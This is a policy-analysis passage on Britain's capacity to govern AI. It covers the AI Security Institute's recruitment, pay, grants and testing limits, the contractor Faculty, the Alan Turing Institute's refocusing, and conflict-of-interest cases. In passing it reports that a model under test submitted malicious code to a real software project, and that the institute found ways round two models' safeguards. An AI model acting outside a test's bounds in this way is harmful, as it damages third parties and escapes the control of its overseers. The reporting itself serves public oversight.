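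The study used machine learning to predict the revenue of 451 companies with full records. The number of employees accounted for about 75% of the model's explanatory power, which is unsurprising because large companies usually sell more. The best predictor of revenue per employee, at 84%, was a score based on the AI terms a company used to describe itself. That score may reflect real technical breadth or just better marketing. Small companies don't have to publish their revenue, so the sample misses many of the young companies that universities produce.

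The study did not include ownership as a variable. It classed a company as active unless it had closed or was in a process such as liquidation, so Graphcore would count as active both before and after SoftBank bought it. Researchers could add ownership, but simply comparing foreign-owned companies with the rest would still mislead, because some buyers choose the strongest companies while others rescue failing ones.

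The evidence lacks a comparison between companies sold abroad and similar ones that stayed independent or found a British buyer. Researchers would need to match them on age, product, revenue, staff and remaining cash before the sale, then follow their British jobs and research spending for perhaps ten years. They should also follow the founders and senior engineers, because a new company they start might make up for the loss of the old one. Companies whose foreign sale collapsed for reasons unrelated to their performance would be an especially useful comparison group, though there may be too few in AI alone.

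Maria Guadalupe, Olga Kuzmina and Catherine Thomas found that multinational companies tended to buy the more productive Spanish manufacturers, and that those firms innovated more after the purchase, partly because the new owner gave them access to foreign markets. This is encouraging for Oxford Ionics and perhaps for Graphcore. But a team of AI researchers is easier to move than a factory, and the study did not measure whether Spain kept control of technology it might one day need.

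## Effects on the government's capacity to govern AI

The British government can regulate AI companies it doesn't own, but it needs staff who understand what those companies make. It gave this need as its reason for setting up a testing institute in 2023. A state's capacity to govern AI is its ability to test models, judge companies' technical claims, write workable rules and act on them without depending on those companies. Testing models and judging claims require people with the same training as AI founders, often from the same university departments and companies.

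### How the AI Security Institute recruits

The AI Security Institute grew out of a government taskforce and opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. That figure probably includes only technical staff, since the institute says it has over 100 technical staff. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a summary of an interview with Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, put the total at about 200.

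Ordinary civil service salaries would attract few machine-learning researchers, so the AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance". One of its adverts for research scientists offered £125,000 to £135,000 at one senior level, made up of a £68,770 base salary and the allowance. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary, or about £19,900 a year at that level. The maximum pay below the senior leadership is £145,000. The New York Times reported that many staff had turned down offers worth millions and that some described the work as a "tour of duty".

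The government pays some of its AI managers more than these scientists earn. In July 2026 it advertised a job promoting AI across departments at up to £163,000, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026).

The institute's advert for research scientists asks for evidence of excellent research, such as published papers or technical reports. A doctorate is the usual way to build such a record, but it isn't the only one. A 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. The institute has hired leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and two Oxford professors, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, have served as research directors. It also takes secondees, who work there temporarily while another organisation employs them. It doesn't appear to publish how many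 secondees it has or who employs them.

For technical jobs, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle. Some roles don't need it, but the standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually ten. A researcher arriving from California may therefore be unable to join the classified discussions where their knowledge would be most useful. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes this problem and adds that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff.

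There seems to be no published turnover rate for the AI Security Institute, but its leadership changed a great deal in 2026. Around the middle of the year, the institute listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer and Irving as chief scientist. By the end of November, all three had left those posts. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. Leung gave up her full-time jobs for personal reasons, became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October, the institute was also inviting interest in the post of research director.

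The turnover looks a little worse than it was, because an interim director is supposed to leave. An organisation that recruits people for a limited period should also expect them to go. But it then has to train successors continually, and companies that have worked with the same government researchers for years will have to build working relationships with new ones.

### Research grants and the Alignment Project

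The institute also funds researchers it doesn't employ. By mid-2026 it said its research grants totalled over £15 million. One early scheme, run with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, offered up to £200,000 per project for work on how AI might harm society and how to prevent that harm.

The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to check that they do. Grants can reach £1 million, and Amazon also provides computing power for some projects. In February 2026 the government announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries, and put the total fund at £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, and other backers include Microsoft and Anthropic.

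A grant lets a mathematician or computer scientist work on a safety problem without leaving a university, and the institute gains outside specialists it can consult. But many of them work abroad, and a grant doesn't oblige anyone to advise the British government afterwards. The scheme adds more to the worldwide supply of safety researchers than to the number the state can call on in an emergency.

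### What the institute can test and what it can't compel

In spring 2026 the institute tested whether AI models could carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The New York Times reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Few governments could have set or judged such a test. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April but withheld it from the public. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access, and it published results within six days.

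In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests in fields including chemistry, biology and cyber security. A minister told Parliament that the tests had found many vulnerabilities in companies' models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The red team reports these to the developers, who try to fix them.

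The AI Security Institute's own methods have also failed. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute published an analysis in October and described how it had tightened security around its tests and what remained to be done. It reported no harm from the incident. But a government that tests models for dangerous abilities has to contain those models, which takes security engineers as well as machine-learning researchers.

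The institute is not a regulator. Oliver Ilott, then its director, said that companies submitted models because they wanted to know about problems, and that the institute could not force them to, according to MLex. The institute also doesn't learn how companies train their leading models. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that the company had released a model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September.

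The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, found ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, the state has no statutory right to examine a model and no power to halt a release, and incident reporting isn't compulsory. The committee wants legislation to fill these gaps. Companies would then have to act on the institute's technical judgement, but they might also be less candid than they are with a body that can't punish them. Losing some candour seems acceptable, since companies can already refuse a test.

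AI expertise is also unevenly spread across the state. Britain relies on existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, and the Tony Blair Institute has warned that many of these regulators lack resources, powers and technical knowledge. A good testing team in London doesn't by itself help a regulator decide whether a landlord's screening software discriminates.

Parliament has sometimes struggled to access existing expertise. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

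### Faculty

Some of the government's AI expertise has come from a private company that began by helping scientists move from universities into industry. Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andrew Brookes founded ASI Data Science in London in 2014. Its fellowship trained people with science doctorates for several weeks and placed them on projects in companies, which often hired them. The founders renamed the company Faculty in 2019. By then it was also a consultancy that built AI systems for clients.

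Faculty analysed data for the Vote Leave campaign in 2016. Two years later it built software for the Home Office to recognise Islamic State propaganda videos, at a cost of £600,000. During the pandemic it helped the NHS forecast demand for hospital beds. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the company had won public contracts worth at least £26.6 million over the years. Its sales in its latest financial year were £32 million, so the government was an important customer.

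Faculty has also tested models for the AI Security Institute. The Guardian reported that the company had experience putting AI on military drones and helped clients use OpenAI's models. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at Bristol, told the newspaper that companies supporting the institute needed to avoid conflicts with their other work. Faculty replied that it had rigorous ethical policies. No evidence has emerged that Faculty's other work changed a test result, but outsiders can't easily check because the institute keeps much of its research private.

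In January 2026 the global consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, for over $1 billion according to press reports, and named Warner as Accenture's chief technology officer. A month earlier Accenture had announced partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Faculty's new owner therefore has a commercial interest in the success of two companies whose models the institute tests.

Contractors are useful when the government needs a skill quickly or for a short time. Faculty's early fellowship suggests that the skills transfer easily between fields, since the same physicist could go from a laboratory to a bank to a hospital forecasting project. But a contractor can change owner, raise its prices or move its best people to another client. The institute should do its most sensitive tests with its own staff and publish a list of the companies that help with the rest.

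### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute has had more difficulty deciding what it is for. The government and a group of universities established it in 2015 as a national institute for data science, and its remit expanded to include AI two years later. Its researchers worked on health, the environment, defence and many other subjects. A minister contrasted the Turing's role as the national institute for the wider field with the AI Security Institute's narrower focus on risk (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

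Critics thought the Alan Turing Institute did too many small projects, and staff had lost confidence in its managers. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to the institute asking it to concentrate on defence and national security and to change its leadership. He suggested that its public funding could depend on this. The Stack reported that the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, and chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to do more on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", and set up a working group with senior officials. Staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse.

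Innes resigned that September. One employee said her departure alone wouldn't fix the institute because other senior people had been there longer, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. The institute said it was already moving from many projects to a more focused approach.

By October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute was recruiting in line with its new direction. Its job advert, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a permanent post in fundamental research. A government with its own specialists in building language models would find it easier to judge companies' claims about their models.

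Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had a reasonable case for focusing the Alan Turing Institute on defence, because universities can do most general AI research without a national institute. But defence researchers often can't publish, and researchers who want to work on health or climate may go elsewhere. The dispute also shows how far an institute that depends on public money can resist a minister, which matters if people expect it to give independent advice.

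### The AI Taskforce

Burnham's government announced the prime minister's AI Taskforce on 24 July 2026. It directs AI strategy and promotes AI across public services, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce reports to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and to the head of the civil service. Ilott became the taskforce's senior official in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), so at least one person with long experience of the AI Security Institute stayed in government.

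The AI Security Institute moved into the same part of the Cabinet Office as the taskforce, so its warnings can now reach the prime minister quickly. On 29 November its directors wrote to Burnham that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, and he read the passage to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

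Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised that the institute would publish proposals for international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Few research organisations could get such a response within a day. However, the taskforce also exists to make departments use more AI. Vallance praised Potential Sciences in the Cabinet Office's announcement of Sovereign AI's investment. If the institute finds a fault in a product that the taskforce wants hospitals to buy, the same ministers will receive both bodies' findings. Publishing the test results would make the fault harder for them to ignore.

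### Competition for the same graduates

When the state hires a machine-learning researcher, a British startup or university may lose one. The AI Security Institute can offer more than £100,000, a secure job and access to unreleased models, which a company with six months of funding can't match. Public bodies also compete with each other. The Alan Turing Institute's salary for a language-model specialist overlaps with what the AI Security Institute pays senior scientists, and the AI Security Institute offers up to £20,000 more at the next level.

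But the institute's technical staff, built up over three years, is less than half the size of the annual intake of 230 students planned for the government's 17 newest AI doctoral centres. Some of the staff came from abroad, and others might have joined American companies if the institute hadn't existed. The effect could still be serious in a narrow specialism such as alignment, where hiring one person may remove the only potential doctoral supervisor. Joint posts with universities would reduce that loss.

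People who leave government may also take what they learned there into companies. A former tester who founds a company that checks AI systems would benefit the economy, and the MPs' committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of such checks. Nobody appears to have counted how many former staff have founded such companies.

### Declared interests and later jobs

Matt Clifford, the co-founder of Entrepreneur First, advised two prime ministers on AI and wrote the government's 2025 AI plan. He also chaired ARIA, the public agency that funds high-risk research. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic while remaining chair. They applied the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, which requires members to declare their interests and manage any conflict. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials had agreed in August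 that Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not pass on information from ARIA.

Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected to the arrangement in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the safeguards had lasted five days. Clifford stayed until 6 November for a transition, during which ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to BIST every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

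Onwurah said that questions remained about how officials had cleared the arrangement, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, complained that British startups would now compete against their supposed champion. The officials followed a process, and there is no sign that Clifford broke a rule, but they were wrong to think that stepping out of meetings could solve the problem. ARIA's hardware research could affect every large AI company, so a chair who avoided all decisions about it would have missed a large part of the job.

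Ian Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's co-founder and chair, removed his conflict of interest more thoroughly by selling his early stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, looked likely to reach $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 then could have grown to about $22.5 million, before dilution. Selling leaves no doubt about a person's motives, but requiring everyone to sell would put off some of the people the institute most wants, especially those with private-company shares they can't easily sell.

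Ministers can have these conflicts too. In 2020 the Guardian reported that Theodore Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister, held shares worth £90,000 in Faculty while the government was giving it contracts. He had declared them, as the rules require. Declaring an interest makes it public, but someone else still has to keep the minister out of decisions about the company.

The Business Appointment Rules apply to ministers and civil servants, including the institute's employees, for up to two years after they leave government. Whether a civil servant needs approval for a new job depends on seniority and past dealings with the employer. The government can ask for a waiting period or forbid the person to lobby former colleagues. In October 2025, the government abolished the committee that advised on the most senior cases. The Civil Service Commission now handles these cases for senior officials, and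 the prime minister's adviser on standards handles them for ministers. Departments decide all other cases.

These rules are weak in practice because they are hard to enforce against someone who has already left. They also don't normally cover the chair of a body like ARIA, who isn't a civil servant. If tougher rules made researchers wait two years before returning to industry, some might never join the government, because two years is a very long time in machine learning. A shorter wait, with a strict ban on lobbying and on using confidential test results, would provide most of the same protection. The government could also publish how many staff leave the institute for companies it tests.

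Despite these risks, people who have worked inside the companies are useful to the government. Someone who has trained a large model knows which safety claims are easy to make but hard to prove, where a company might hide a weak result, and how long a promised fix should take. The institute would have found it much harder to build its tests without former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For technical jobs, hiring such people and managing their conflicts of interest is better than relying on officials who have no conflicts but can't interpret the results.

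### Academics who depend on companies

Governments also look to universities for independent advice, but many AI academics have links to companies. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2021 that, at four leading North American universities, most of the AI academics whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. There seems to be no equivalent count for Britain, though DeepMind's professorships and the companies' contributions to the Alignment Project show that such links exist.

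Access to AI models may matter more than money. An academic who wants to study an unreleased model needs the company's permission, and one who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about being refused next time. The state faces the same pressure, since the AI Security Institute relies on companies to grant access voluntarily and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe.

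Company funding doesn't prove that a researcher's conclusions were changed. In the Alignment Project, a public body runs the competition, and each company has less influence over any one project because several pool their money. Public money also brings pressure, as staff at the Alan Turing Institute found. The best protection is probably a mixture of funders, with a right to publish written into each grant. Researchers also need a legal route to access that doesn't depend on the company's approval, and Parliament would have to create it.

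### Whether British firms are easier to govern

So far there is little evidence that the government has more influence over AI companies that started in British universities. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its founders include people who spent years at UCL. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused it of breaking an international safety pledge over the release of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute for testing only after the release.

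American companies have often cooperated with the government despite having no British roots. Narayan called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had anything similar, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A British prime minister can evidently also reach the heads of large foreign laboratories by phone. Before he spoke to MPs in November, Burnham had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI.

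American authorities have much greater power over these companies. Aldane reports in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to disable access to its Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds, and that the company did so. Britain had tested both models but couldn't have given that order. British courts could more easily reach a laboratory with its managers, computers and owners in Britain, and Ineffable Intelligence may become such a laboratory. But until Parliament gives the government the power to require tests, a British company can refuse one as freely as Anthropic did.

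Parliament could also set conditions for foreign companies that sell here, which would cover far more of the models that people in Britain use. A large company might respond by withholding its newest model from British customers, and ministers would be more willing to risk that if they had good alternatives at home. British companies could therefore strengthen the government's position even if the government had no special influence over them. They could also weaken that position, because ministers who have invested public money in a national champion may be slow to restrict its products.
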